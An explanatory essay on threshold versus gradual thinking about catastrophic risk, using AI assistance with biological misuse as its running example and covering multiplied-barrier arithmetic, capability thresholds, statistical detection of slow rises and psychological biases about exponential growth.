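# Threshold and gradual thinking about catastrophic risk, and the timing of rules on AI and biology

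## What do threshold thinking and gradual thinking each claim?

Threshold thinking and gradual thinking are two ways of judging a danger that changes over time. In threshold thinking, a risk is acceptable until it crosses a defined line, and from then on it calls for action. In gradual thinking, risk rises by degrees, and each increase matters even if it crosses no line. The difference matters for artificial intelligence because AI models improve with each release, while the companies that build them have mostly promised stronger safeguards only once a model reaches a stated level of ability.

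In an invented example, a company sells an AI model that helps people work out why a laboratory experiment failed, and it releases a new version every four months. The first version answers 41 of a fixed set of 100 test questions correctly, and each later version answers three more than the one before. The company has announced that it will start strict checks on its customers once a version answers 70 correctly.

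On the threshold view, nobody has a decision to make for three years. The tenth version scores 68, and the company sells it on the same terms as the first. Four months later the eleventh scores 71 and the checks begin. On the gradual view, the tool has been growing more useful since the second version to every customer, including the rare one with bad intentions. The tenth version is 27 points better than the first, and the step from 68 to 71 is the same size as each of the nine steps before it, so it seems odd that only this step should trigger checks.

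Both descriptions fit the same scores. The gradual thinker has something to say about every version, while the threshold thinker has nothing to say about the first ten. But the threshold thinker can name the day the company must act, which the gradual thinker will struggle to do.

### Danger, knowledge and response

People who argue about this often confuse three questions: whether the danger grows suddenly or gradually, whether our knowledge of it does, and whether the response should.

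The question about danger is confusing partly because "risk" has several meanings. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, lists four common ones: an unwanted event, the cause of that event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. Someone who uses the word to mean the event will see a sudden change when it happens, even though its probability may have been rising for years. The probability can also rise suddenly, since small gains against several obstacles can combine to increase it steeply. Two people can therefore agree on the whole history of a disaster and still disagree about whether the risk was sudden.

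People tend to learn about a danger in steps, however the danger itself changes. If the invented company had tested only its first and eleventh versions, its records would show a jump from 41 to 71, even though no sudden jump occurred. The reverse also happens, when a model may already have passed a threshold but the evidence is too poor to tell. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports a similar problem in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Some of its models had clearly come close to its thresholds, but the company could not establish whether they had passed them.

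Some responses to a danger are all-or-nothing. For example, a law takes effect on a certain date, and a company either checks who its customers are or it doesn't. Other responses can increase as the danger grows. A company can test its models more often or employ more people to look for misuse. Even if we know that a danger rises smoothly, we still have to decide which kind of response to use.

### The basic terms

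A barrier is anything that makes a harmful act hard, such as cost, skill, materials, time or the chance of being caught. Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a tool than without it. An uplift trial measures this by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only other resources, often just the internet.

Uplift therefore depends on a baseline, the earlier state to which the new measurement is compared, and the choice of baseline can reveal or hide a slow rise. In the invented case, the tenth version gives an uplift of three points over the ninth and 27 over the first. Companies had chosen different baselines as of May 2025, according to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI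 with the tools of 2021, and Amazon with other publicly available research and tools. If the baseline moves with the market, each new model can look like a small addition while the absolute level of ability keeps climbing. Using a fixed year prevents this, but the brief warns that a fixed year may prove too rigid in the long run because the world outside the model also changes. It leaves the right baseline as an open question.

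Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the comparison as a formula. For each route by which someone could misuse a model,

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

They calculate this for each route with and without AI, then add up the differences to get the total harm that AI adds. The calculation expresses the gradual view mathematically, because none of the three factors has a natural step and a slight change in any of them changes the total. They also scale the result by how a company releases the model. A model that anyone can download and modify may add more harm than the same model behind a company's own service, so a test score alone does not determine the size of the risk.

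A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which an AI developer says it needs stronger safeguards. A risk threshold instead states an unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm. The Frontier Model Forum considers risk thresholds more direct but harder to apply, and describes capability thresholds as a compromise. In biology, the companies' capability thresholds had converged on much the same test: whether a model significantly helps people with little scientific training create a biological threat, compared with other available resources. "Significantly" has no agreed meaning, and each company decides for itself how much help is too much.

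A trigger is an observable event paired in advance with a specific action. In the invented case, the event is a score of 70 and the action is the start of customer checks. Anthropic built its first safety policy, in 2023, from such pairs. If a model exceeded a certain level of ability, the company would bring in stricter safeguards. Anthropic also hoped that reaching an important threshold would be a good moment to persuade governments and other companies to act. That hope depends on threshold thinking about all three questions, because it requires a real change in the danger, a test that can detect the change, and people ready to respond to the result.

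### Why biology is the usual example

An AI model can give advice about biology, but causing harm with biology also takes physical work. The Frontier Model Forum notes that information alone may not overcome the need for a laboratory and materials. *Understanding AI enabled biological threats*, from the University of Cambridge, says that written instructions from a model are also unlikely to make up for a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. It adds that more interactive teaching and more laboratory automation might lower this barrier.

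How much protection is left is disputed. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge and may create a false sense of security. Transformer's article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* grants that language models cannot run experiments but warns against underrating the value of a better way to search. Jasper Götting of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio told Transformer that typing a question and getting the pieces already assembled is very different from searching for them and probably failing.

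The disagreement is over how far each barrier has fallen and for whom, and nobody can settle it by direct test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that studies of AI help with weapons development could break national security laws or international treaties, and that publishing the results could be harmful. Researchers often measure help with similar but harmless laboratory tasks instead. So in biology, the danger may rise gradually while company policies set fixed thresholds, and the evidence can't directly show whether a model has crossed one.

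### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh gives the best-developed version of the contrast in writing about AI. She writes about existential risk, the possibility of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, the risk from AI is that abrupt, large-scale events lead to such an outcome. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up over time and weaken society's ability to recover, until one further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

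Her example of a decisive catastrophe is an old thought experiment in which someone gives a superintelligent system the goal of making paperclips, and it takes over the world's resources to make them. She illustrates the accumulative kind with an invented 2040 in which manipulation, security threats (including biological ones), surveillance, economic upheaval and rights violations have all been getting worse together. A cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people who no longer trust what they read or hear cannot organise a recovery.

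There might be hardly any damage to record before a decisive catastrophe. The trouble would start in a single system and spread through everything connected to it faster than anyone could correct it, so the only useful warning would probably be what that system was able to do. An accumulative catastrophe would follow plenty of damage from many AI systems in many sectors, and most of that damage would look manageable. Kasirzadeh draws this path as a zigzag that climbs overall despite partial recoveries, so someone who checked during a recovery could honestly report that things were improving. The last shock might be quite modest, but it would do far more harm than the same shock would have done ten years earlier.

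In a commentary for the journal *Philosophy of AI*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives more familiar examples. Nuclear war is a decisive risk, because a few people control the weapons and could start one on purpose. A financial crisis is an accumulative risk. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so these shortages did not lead to stricter rules. The system looked sound until reserves fell below a tipping point.

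I don't think decisive risk matches threshold thinking, or accumulative risk gradual thinking. As Vredenburgh's commentary points out, a decisive risk can also build up choice by choice, since each decision to release a slightly more advanced system adds a little to the total probability of disaster. And under the accumulative hypothesis, the gradual build-up ends in a sudden collapse. An AI-assisted biological attack could follow the same pattern, happening on a single day after a slow loss of barriers made it possible, even if it were far smaller than the catastrophes Kasirzadeh writes about.

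Her paper shows that the accumulative path is coherent but gives little evidence of how likely it is. The 2040 story is a thought experiment, and she calls for simulations to test the idea. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. They show a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, he argues, whereas people usually notice, organise and push back, which can slow or reverse a trend. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), whom he criticises, had anticipated part of this objection in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They describe a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, and argue that resistance in one area is hard to sustain because pressure from the others undermines it. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits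 on shaping policy and public opinion. Vredenburgh's bank example also suggests that people don't push back against a weakness they cannot see. Jedlička's objection still counts against anyone who treats a slow rise as bound to continue, but much less against the claim that each increase matters while it lasts.

### Gradual danger, fixed lines

Someone can believe that a danger rises gradually and still want fixed thresholds for action. Kasirzadeh, for example, asks for monitoring systems with "clear thresholds" to signal when accumulated disruptions are approaching dangerous levels. Anterola and colleagues start from a quantity that varies continuously and use it to look for common minimum thresholds, so that outsiders can compare companies and check whether a model has crossed one. For biology, they found the evidence too limited to support a number. The case for such thresholds is that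 people can agree on them beforehand and verify them afterwards, and this holds even if the danger does not change abruptly at that point.

The opposite combination also makes sense. Someone who expects a sudden jump but has no idea where it will come may prefer precautions that tighten a little with every release over a single line that could be in the wrong place.

So a gradual thinker could accept the invented company's line at 70. She would want to know why the company chose 70 and not 60, what it plans to do at 50, and whether it compares each new version with the last one or with the first.

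## How can small gains add up to a sudden danger?

A harmful act that takes several steps can fail at any of them. A would-be attacker may have the money but not the skill, or have both and get caught. In the simplest mathematical model, an attempt succeeds only if the person gets past every barrier, so the chance of success is a product:

chance of success = p1 × p2 × ... × pn

Here n is the number of barriers, p1 is the chance of getting past the first, p2 is the chance of getting past the second after passing the first, and so on. The product shrinks quickly as barriers are added. If each barrier stops nine in ten of the people who reach it, one barrier lets through 10%, two let through 1%, and five let through 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

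Suppose, for illustration, that an act has five such barriers, that the chance of getting past each one is 10%, and that each release of an AI model multiplies that chance by 1.3. The first release raises each chance to 13%, which does not sound alarming.

| Releases so far | Chance of passing each barrier | Chance of passing all five | Percentage points added by the latest release |
|---|---|---|---|
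| 0 | 10% | 0.001% | – |
| 2 | 17% | 0.014% | 0.01 |
| 4 | 29% | 0.19% | 0.14 |
| 6 | 48% | 2.6% | 1.9 |
| 7 | 63% | 9.7% | 7.1 |
| 8 | 82% | 36% | 26 |

Every release multiplied the chance of success by the same factor, about 3.7 (1.3 to the fifth power). The chance started so close to zero that the first release added less than 0.003 of a percentage point, but the eighth added about 26 points. If the releases came every four months, like those of the invented company, the chance would be about one in 500 after sixteen months and more than one in three after another sixteen.

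On an ordinary graph this looks like a flat line that rises steeply at the end, but on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, it is a straight line. The seventh release had the same proportional effect as the earlier ones, though someone who saw only the first graph would probably conclude that something dramatic happened around then. The rise has to level off soon, because a ninth release would otherwise take each chance past 100%. The curve is steepest just before it levels off.

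Economists have found the same pattern in ordinary work. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) modelled production processes in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can spoil the result. He found that output rises steeply with skill, because a worker who is slightly better at every task is much more likely to finish the job successfully.

### When one barrier holds

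If AI makes four of the barriers easier but leaves unchanged the fifth, which still stops nine people in ten, each release multiplies the chance of success by about 2.9. After eight releases, the chance is about 4.4% instead of 36%. It can never exceed 10%, however easy the other four barriers become.

This is a good reason to be reassured by a strong remaining barrier. In biology, for example, Anterola and colleagues expect even a great deal of help with information to add little while the physical steps remain hard.

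But the chance of success stays low only while the fifth barrier is hard to pass. If a new technology after the eighth release raises the chance of passing that barrier from 10% to 82%, level with the others, the chance of success jumps from 4.4% to 36%. If the same technology had arrived before the first release, the chance would have gone from 0.001% to 0.008%, and probably nobody would have noticed. The technology adds far more risk in the first case because the other four barriers had already become easier to pass, which looked harmless while the fifth held.

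Each of the five barriers became about eight times easier to pass, and the order of multiplication makes no difference, so each contributed equally to the final 36%. Even so, people will naturally blame the last barrier to fall, since they saw the danger appear when it fell.

If the hardest step is still hard, that can justify calling today's risk low, but it doesn't show that progress on the easier steps is harmless. Anterola and colleagues think the physical barriers in biology still work but are weakening. They call the comfort these barriers provide "a monitored, time-limited assumption rather than a standing fact".

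### The same arithmetic in AI tests

Anterola and colleagues describe a test in which an AI model has to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed the whole attack in none of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April, completed it in six of ten.

That jump could have come from much smaller gains on each step. If the steps were independent, a model that got each one right 90% of the time would finish about 3% of its attempts, and one that got each right 98.4% of the time would finish about 60%. The real steps are not independent, so these figures only show what is possible. Still, a score of none out of ten is very weak evidence of how close a model is to succeeding.

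A similar question arises about "emergent abilities", which small language models seem to lack and larger ones seem to acquire suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that the suddenness may come from the scoring. If a test counts only completely correct answers, scores can jump even though a finer measure, such as the probability the model assigns to each correct word, improves smoothly.

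*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tests this idea by examining each step of a task. Across 19 models, scores stayed near zero up to a certain amount of training computation and then rose sharply. A simple trend fitted to the weaker models accurately predicted how the five best would do at every step except the last, which in one part of the test was a simple division. The paper suggests that the jump came from errors accumulating across steps, not from a new ability.

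The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that performance on some tasks, including translation from French to English, still rose sharply when the scoring gave partial credit. But its most striking example, three-digit addition, is weaker than it looks. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. The score rose tenfold in the last step, but the model was more than thirteen times larger. In the step before, the score rose eightfold with a model only about twice the size.

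So multiplied barriers are one way for a smooth improvement to look sudden, but some improvements may really be sudden.

### Where the simple version goes wrong

The worked example treats the barriers as unrelated, which they rarely are. A person who is good at one difficult laboratory task is probably good at others. In an extreme case, a tenth of those who try can get past all five barriers and everyone else fails at every one. Each barrier on its own still stops nine people in ten, but the chance of success is 10%, ten thousand times higher than the 0.001% in the table. If each release multiplied the number of capable people by 1.3, the chance of success would also rise by a factor of 1.3, rather than 3.7. Related barriers therefore make the early danger greater and its later growth more gradual.

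The formula can handle this if each chance refers only to people who have got past the earlier barriers. In the extreme case, the first chance is 10% and the other four are 100%. Anterola and colleagues define their chances this way and would estimate them separately for attackers with different levels of skill. Defining the chances this way makes the multiplication exact, but someone still has to find the right numbers, and partial successes are awkward to count. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) acknowledges that its calculations treat each step as a success or a failure, although a half-finished step can make a later one harder.

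People also find ways round barriers, and the 10% cap holds only if nobody finds another route. If one route past a barrier works 10% of the time, adding a second, unrelated route with the same odds raises the chance that at least one works to 19%. In the case where four barriers fell and one held, this would nearly double the 4.4%. Anterola and colleagues therefore warn that treating a barrier with several routes past it as a single obstacle understates the risk.

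The table also describes a single attempt, while the danger to society depends on how many people try. At a success rate of 0.19%, one attempt will almost certainly fail, but a hundred independent attempts give about a 17% chance of at least one success. AI could also increase the number of attempts, if people who would once have given up now think they might succeed.

Very few people want to cause mass harm, so suppose there is only one serious attempt every twenty years. The yearly risk in the example is then about one in 10,000 after four releases and 1.8% after eight. Each figure is twenty times smaller than it would be with an attempt every year, but the risk still becomes 190 times greater between the fourth release and the eighth. If almost nobody intends harm, the danger may stay low for a long time, but it can still rise.

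### Why biological attacks are rare

Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with long laboratory experience about why there had not been more. In terms of the formula, at least one of the chances must be very small. The experts disagree about which one, and their answers lead to different expectations about AI.

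Olvera's answer is partly about motive. Biological weapons are hard to aim or time, and someone with almost any practical goal has cheaper and more predictable ways to do harm. She argues that AI may not change this much because it also makes other kinds of attack easier. This seems right for attackers who compare their options sensibly. It is less reassuring about someone drawn to biology for its own sake, and Olvera allows that economic upheaval could produce new kinds of attackers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation agrees that political and social factors matter. It says scientific advances may gradually bring biological weapons closer to terrorists' reach, but that technical progress alone doesn't justify exaggerating the threat.

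Others put more weight on skill. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies failed attempts by states and terrorists to obtain biological weapons, argues in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* that policymakers still underestimate how hard the steps are. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* adds that assessments often overlook how hard it is to combine the stages into a working whole. If so, combining the stages is a separate barrier that a list of individual skills would leave out.

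The skill barrier may not last. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, considers it real today but writes that "None of these difficulties is permanent". She also warns that forecasts based only on what AI models know from books would give no warning if AI tools began to gain practical skill. A reader who had worked with DNA replied that the essay exaggerates how much expert technique most of the work needs. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, went further, titling part of an interview with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange "The end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier".

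Experts who multiply in the same way can still reach very different estimates. Olvera asked two of them how many Americans have the resources to misuse the genetic blueprint of a virus. Matt Sharkey of RAND began with about 100,000 academics, removed those without the right skills or equipment, and was left with 6,000 to 10,000. Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network began with 400,000 to 700,000 people. He kept one in ten for knowledge, one in ten for equipment and one in a hundred for the chance to work unsupervised for long enough, which left 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard one technical step is and whether colleagues would notice. Montague's figure may be too low because people with the knowledge are more likely than others to work where the equipment is, so multiplying the two shares as if they were unrelated removes too many people.

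The most complete calculation comes from Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI. It concerns a single person or very small group who deliberately starts an epidemic. Righetti multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people of each type, from laboratory biologists to the general public
- the share who could do the technical work
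- the share who could carry out an attack without being stopped
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

He then supposes that AI lets another 10% of science graduates do the technical work and also helps with planning. Without new safeguards, his estimate of the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%.

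The share of people who would try an attack is by far the smallest of the shares Righetti estimates. He puts it at about three in ten million a year even among biologists with doctorates. In his AI scenario, the number of people able to carry out an attack grows elevenfold, but the yearly risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the newly able people are in groups he thinks are less likely to try. He does, however, double the share who would try among people without laboratory doctorates once AI has made success more likely.

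Righetti equates an increase of less than one percentage point with about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, because an epidemic could kill so many people. His 90% range for the AI scenario is wide, from 0.15% to 13% a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and gave their own estimates, whose medians rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but they were responding to his report and using his categories. Anterola and colleagues also point out that there is no record of sophisticated biological attacks to check such numbers against.

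In an earlier version of this argument, about nuclear terrorism, the political scientist John Mueller drew on work by Michael Levi that divides an attack into 20 steps, all of which must succeed, as Kwok recounts in a University of Ottawa paper. If each step has a 90% chance of success, the whole attempt has about a 12% chance. At 80% per step, the chance falls to about 1%, and at 50% to about one in a million. Experts who disagree modestly about each step can therefore disagree widely about how likely an attack is to succeed.

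Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found that expert estimates of the yearly chance of a nuclear terrorist attack ranged from one in three billion to more than one in two. They conclude that no meaningful number is possible, and that such calculations are most useful for showing where experts disagree. They also want more attention to how terrorists adapt to security measures, which a fixed list of steps leaves out. *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* argues that the consequences would be so terrible that the difference between a 1% and a 20% chance should hardly affect our response. Even if that is right, the difference between 1% and one in three billion surely matters.

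For biology, too, the multiplied-barriers model is better at comparing risk from one year to the next than at estimating its level. Sharkey's and Montague's estimates of how many people are capable today differ by a factor of about 100. The two could still agree that if AI made one of their steps twice as easy and didn't change the others, the number of capable people would double.

### True thresholds

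Some dangers have a physical threshold. In a nuclear chain reaction, each atom that splits releases two or three neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Engineers use the letter k for the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

Suppose a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons. After 1,000 generations with k at 0.99, almost certainly none will be left. With k at 1.01, there will be about 21 million. Moving k from 0.50 to 0.52 is just as large a step, but the reaction dies out quickly either way because k stays below 1.

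Engineers can calculate k by multiplying several factors, such as the chance that a neutron doesn't leak out of the reactor, so k is a product, like the chance of getting past five barriers. But in a reaction the neutrons from each generation start the next, so the reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. An attempt to get past five barriers ends when it works or fails, so raising its chance of success from 0.9% to 1.1% increases the danger, but crossing 1% has no special effect.

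Like the chain reaction, an epidemic has a true threshold, because it grows only if each infected person infects more than one other on average. The chance that someone manages to start an outbreak, however, may rise gradually. Righetti gives a separate figure, about 20%, for the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. AI companies' capability thresholds mostly concern the chance of starting an outbreak, which has no natural threshold.

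## Why is a slow rise missed at the time and obvious afterwards?

In another invented example, a company tests each version of its AI model by giving it to 100 people and counting how many complete a difficult laboratory task. With the first version, 10% succeed. Each later version adds three percentage points, so ten releases later the rate has quadrupled to 40%. But a careful statistician who compares each version only with the one before will probably find no statistically significant difference nearly every time.

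The trouble is chance. Even if exactly 10% of all possible users would succeed, one group of 100 might contain seven successes and the next thirteen. Statisticians measure this scatter with the standard error, the typical size of the variation that chance alone produces. For the difference between two versions with success rates p1 and p2, each tested on 100 people,

standard error = √(p1(1 − p1)/100 + p2(1 − p2)/100)

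With rates of 10% and 13%, the standard error of the gap is 4.5 points. The real gap of three points is about 0.7 standard errors, and researchers usually want about two before they rule out chance. The table shows what the gaps in this series would be if every test result matched the true rate.

| Releases after the first version | Success rate | Gap from the version before, in standard errors | Gap from the first version, in standard errors |
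|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 19% | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 22% | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 25% | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.4 | 5.2 |

No release differs clearly from the one before it, but the gap from the first version passes two standard errors at the fourth release. Real results would vary around these figures, so the fourth release would pass the usual significance test about two times in three.

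"No significant difference" means that chance could explain the gap, but people often misread it as "no change". If 10 in 100 people succeed with one version of a model and 13 in 100 with the next, the results fit anything from a fall of about six points to a rise of about twelve. A test of this size would detect a real three-point rise only about one time in ten. The company would need about 1,800 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Ten reports of "no significant difference" therefore reflect the size of the tests more than the abilities of the models.

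A fixed baseline has its own weaknesses. If only six of the first 100 people succeeded, through bad luck, every later gap would look four points too large. Testing the first version on 400 people would reduce this problem, and the gap would pass two standard errors at the third release instead of the fourth. People tested three years later may also be better at working with any AI model. Running the first version again alongside the newest one would separate the effect of the model from that of users' experience.

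Comparing each release with the one before it can still catch a large jump in capability, but it can't detect a steady rise.

### Adding up small excesses

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a method for noticing when a production process had started to go wrong. An inspector who judges each sample separately will miss a small, lasting fault, because no one sample looks bad enough. Page's method keeps a running total, the cumulative sum, and updates it after every sample:

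S = max(0, previous S + x − k)

Here x is how far the latest result lies above the baseline, and k is a small allowance for ordinary variation. The inspector raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen level, h. Results close to the baseline add nothing on average, because the allowance cancels them, while results that keep coming in slightly high push S up. The rule also stops S from falling below zero, because a long run of good results could otherwise push it so low that a later fault would be hidden.

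In the invented series, suppose the company knows the baseline of 10% accurately and sets k at 1.5 points and h at 12. The first three releases are 3, 6 and 9 points above the baseline. S therefore rises to 1.5, then 6, then 13.5, which passes h and triggers the alarm at the third release.

The method is most useful when the rise is too small to detect in any single test. If the success rate rose to 13% and stayed there, each result would typically be only one standard error above the baseline, but S would grow by about 1.5 points with each test and reach 12 at the eighth.

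A lower h gives an earlier alarm but more false alarms. With h at 6, the alarm would come at the second release in the steadily rising series, and at the fourth test after the single rise to 13%. But a model that never improved would also set off the alarm roughly once in 30 tests, compared with roughly once in 200 with h at 12. A company might accept an h of 6 if an alarm only leads to more testing, but want an h of 12 if it means withdrawing a product.

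None of this works well if the baseline moves. If the company replaced the baseline with its latest result after every release, x would average 3 points each time, no matter how high the success rate had climbed. The alarm would then go off at about the eighth release, when more than a third of users were succeeding.

### Misjudging growth

A steady rise of three points is easier to grasp than growth by multiplication, which people are notably bad at imagining. The chance of getting past several barriers at once can grow this way.

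In a classic 1975 experiment, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years, and asked them to estimate its value five years later. If growth had continued at the same rate, the answer would have been about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it. Psychologists call this underestimation exponential growth bias.

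People expect the series to grow, but far too slowly. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* reports that the earlier answers fit very well with a simple formula in which people act as if the exponent, which sets the speed of growth, were typically less than a fifth of its true size. Someone who used exactly a fifth would continue the pollution series from 148 to about 400. The paper also reports that seeing more of the series did not help.

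In the five-barrier example, the chance of success was 0.19% after four releases. Someone who made the same mistake and used a fifth of the true exponent would expect it to be about 0.5% after eight releases, but it was actually 36%.

Some of this caution might be reasonable. Hardly anything grows exponentially for long, and pollution could not have kept multiplying at that rate, so a participant who guessed far below 22,000 may have sensibly expected it to slow down. But if people were only allowing for a slowdown, their guesses should depend little on how the numbers are presented, and in fact the presentation changes them a lot.

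*Intuition and exponential growth* tested this by asking people to guess how many cases a disease would reach in thirty days, starting from 974. One group learned that cases grow by 26% a day, and the other that they double every three days, which is almost the same speed. The correct answer is about a million. The median guess was 15,000 in the group given the daily rate and 256,000, about seventeen times as high, in the group given the doubling time.

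The participants did even worse when they judged the benefit of slowing the disease down. Cutting daily growth from 26% to 9% would prevent about 986,000 cases, but the median guess was 8,600, and 94% of participants guessed too low. If people make the same mistake about a slowly weakening barrier, they will undervalue an early safeguard even more than they underestimate the danger.

*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* describes an experiment during the COVID-19 pandemic in which 122 people each judged 20 graphs. Despite their recent experience of COVID-19, they greatly underestimated the growth, most of all on an ordinary scale and when the epidemic was further advanced. They did better when a logarithmic scale straightened the curve. This fits with *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), in which 521 participants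 continued straight-line trends precisely and with little bias.

Inverting the numbers can also help. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, people made much smaller errors when the series fell instead of rose, and about a quarter of those shown the falling series as numbers got it right. In the five-barrier example, one could report the average number of attempts per success, which falls from 100,000 to about 27,000 after one release, 7,300 after two and 2,000 after three. This would probably worry more people than a chance of success that rises from 0.001% to 0.05%, though nobody seems to have tried inverting the numbers for AI risks.

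### When the unusual becomes normal

The people in these experiments saw the whole series at once. In ordinary life, people see the numbers over several years and have to compare today's figure with what they remember.

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how quickly people get used to a change. They counted the posts about weather in each county each week, among 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They then compared the counts with local temperatures, using the 1981–1990 average for the same place and week of the year as a fixed reference. Some places had warmed a lot since then, some had hardly changed and others had cooled, so the researchers could see whether people still remarked on a temperature after living with it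 for a while.

People posted more about the weather when a cold week was colder than usual for the place, or when a hot and humid week was hotter than usual. But after about five years of repeated cold spells, similar cold no longer led to extra posts. This suggested that people based their idea of normal weather on the weather two to eight years earlier, especially the most recent part of that period. The results for heat were in the same direction but less precise.

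People might have remarked less on the weather because they had adapted to it, perhaps by buying heaters or air conditioners. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. People still seemed to suffer from conditions they had stopped remarking on.

A moving baseline of this kind can hide a rise of any size. If temperatures go up by 0.05 degrees a year and people compare each year with four years earlier, every year will seem 0.2 degrees warmer than normal, even after eighty years, when the total rise is four degrees. The researchers ran a more realistic version with 40 simulations of this century's climate under high emissions. The warming was very large compared with 1981–2010, but temperatures stayed only slightly above the moving baseline, and on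 average 26% of years seemed cooler than expected.

Tweets are a rough guide to what people notice, because someone can stop posting about warm winters and still know that the climate has changed. The study covers only average temperatures, and it suggests that storms, floods and fires may be harder to get used to.

The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly had described a slower version of the problem in 1995, which he called "shifting baseline syndrome". He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures losses from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and takes those as normal. Pauly mentioned a colleague's grandfather who in the 1920s was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got tangled in his mackerel nets off Denmark. A scientist who began work there after the tuna had gone would not have counted them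 as a loss.

Pauly's short essay relied on anecdotes rather than measurements, but he was writing about professionals with data. In his explanation, a baseline can shift without anyone forgetting it, because new people arrive and nobody gives them the old figures. Moore and colleagues found a shift far quicker than generations turn over, which suggests that the same people can lose track of a baseline within a few years. An AI company that releases a new model every four months could go through fifteen versions in that time.

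### Did the lake freeze?

In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and two other researchers at Princeton University looked for ways to make a gradual change easier to see. Participants read about a fictional town with cold winters, where people skate on the lake. Half saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other half saw a graph that showed only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers matched the graphs so the trend was equally strong in both.

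The 766 people in the analysis then rated how much climate change had affected the town, from 1 to 10. Those who saw the lake record gave an average of 7.5, and those who saw temperatures gave 6.6. People who had seen only the lake record even thought the temperature had changed more (7.3) than people who had seen the temperatures themselves (6.6). The gap in impact ratings was similar with records from five real lakes (7.8 and 6.7). These results are from *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025).

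In another experiment, the researchers asked nearly 400 people whether the record they were shown contained a sudden shift. None of the records did, because the researchers had generated all the data from a steady trend. Even so, 73% of those shown the lake record thought it contained one, compared with 56% of those shown temperatures. The lake group also agreed more closely on the year of the shift. People who perceived a shift rated the impact of climate change higher, whichever graph they were shown.

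Liu and colleagues suggest that this "illusion" may come partly from the data. They used a statistical model to estimate the most likely point of change in each record, and the change points were also clearer in the lake records. Temperatures vary from year to year, so part of a slow rise could be counted as ordinary variation in the model. This is less likely with a yes-or-no record, where a cluster of ice-free years near the end looks like a new situation. But the model could only describe each record as two flat periods with a jump between them, so it could not represent a gradual change.

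Feelings may explain some of the effect, since a lake where nobody can skate sounds sadder than a warm winter. When Liu and colleagues replaced "froze" and "did not freeze" with "below 29°F" and "above 29°F", the ratings fell if the trend was faint but hardly changed if it was clear. The participants also saw eighty years of data in one sitting, and the researchers did not test whether someone who lived beside the lake would react the same way.

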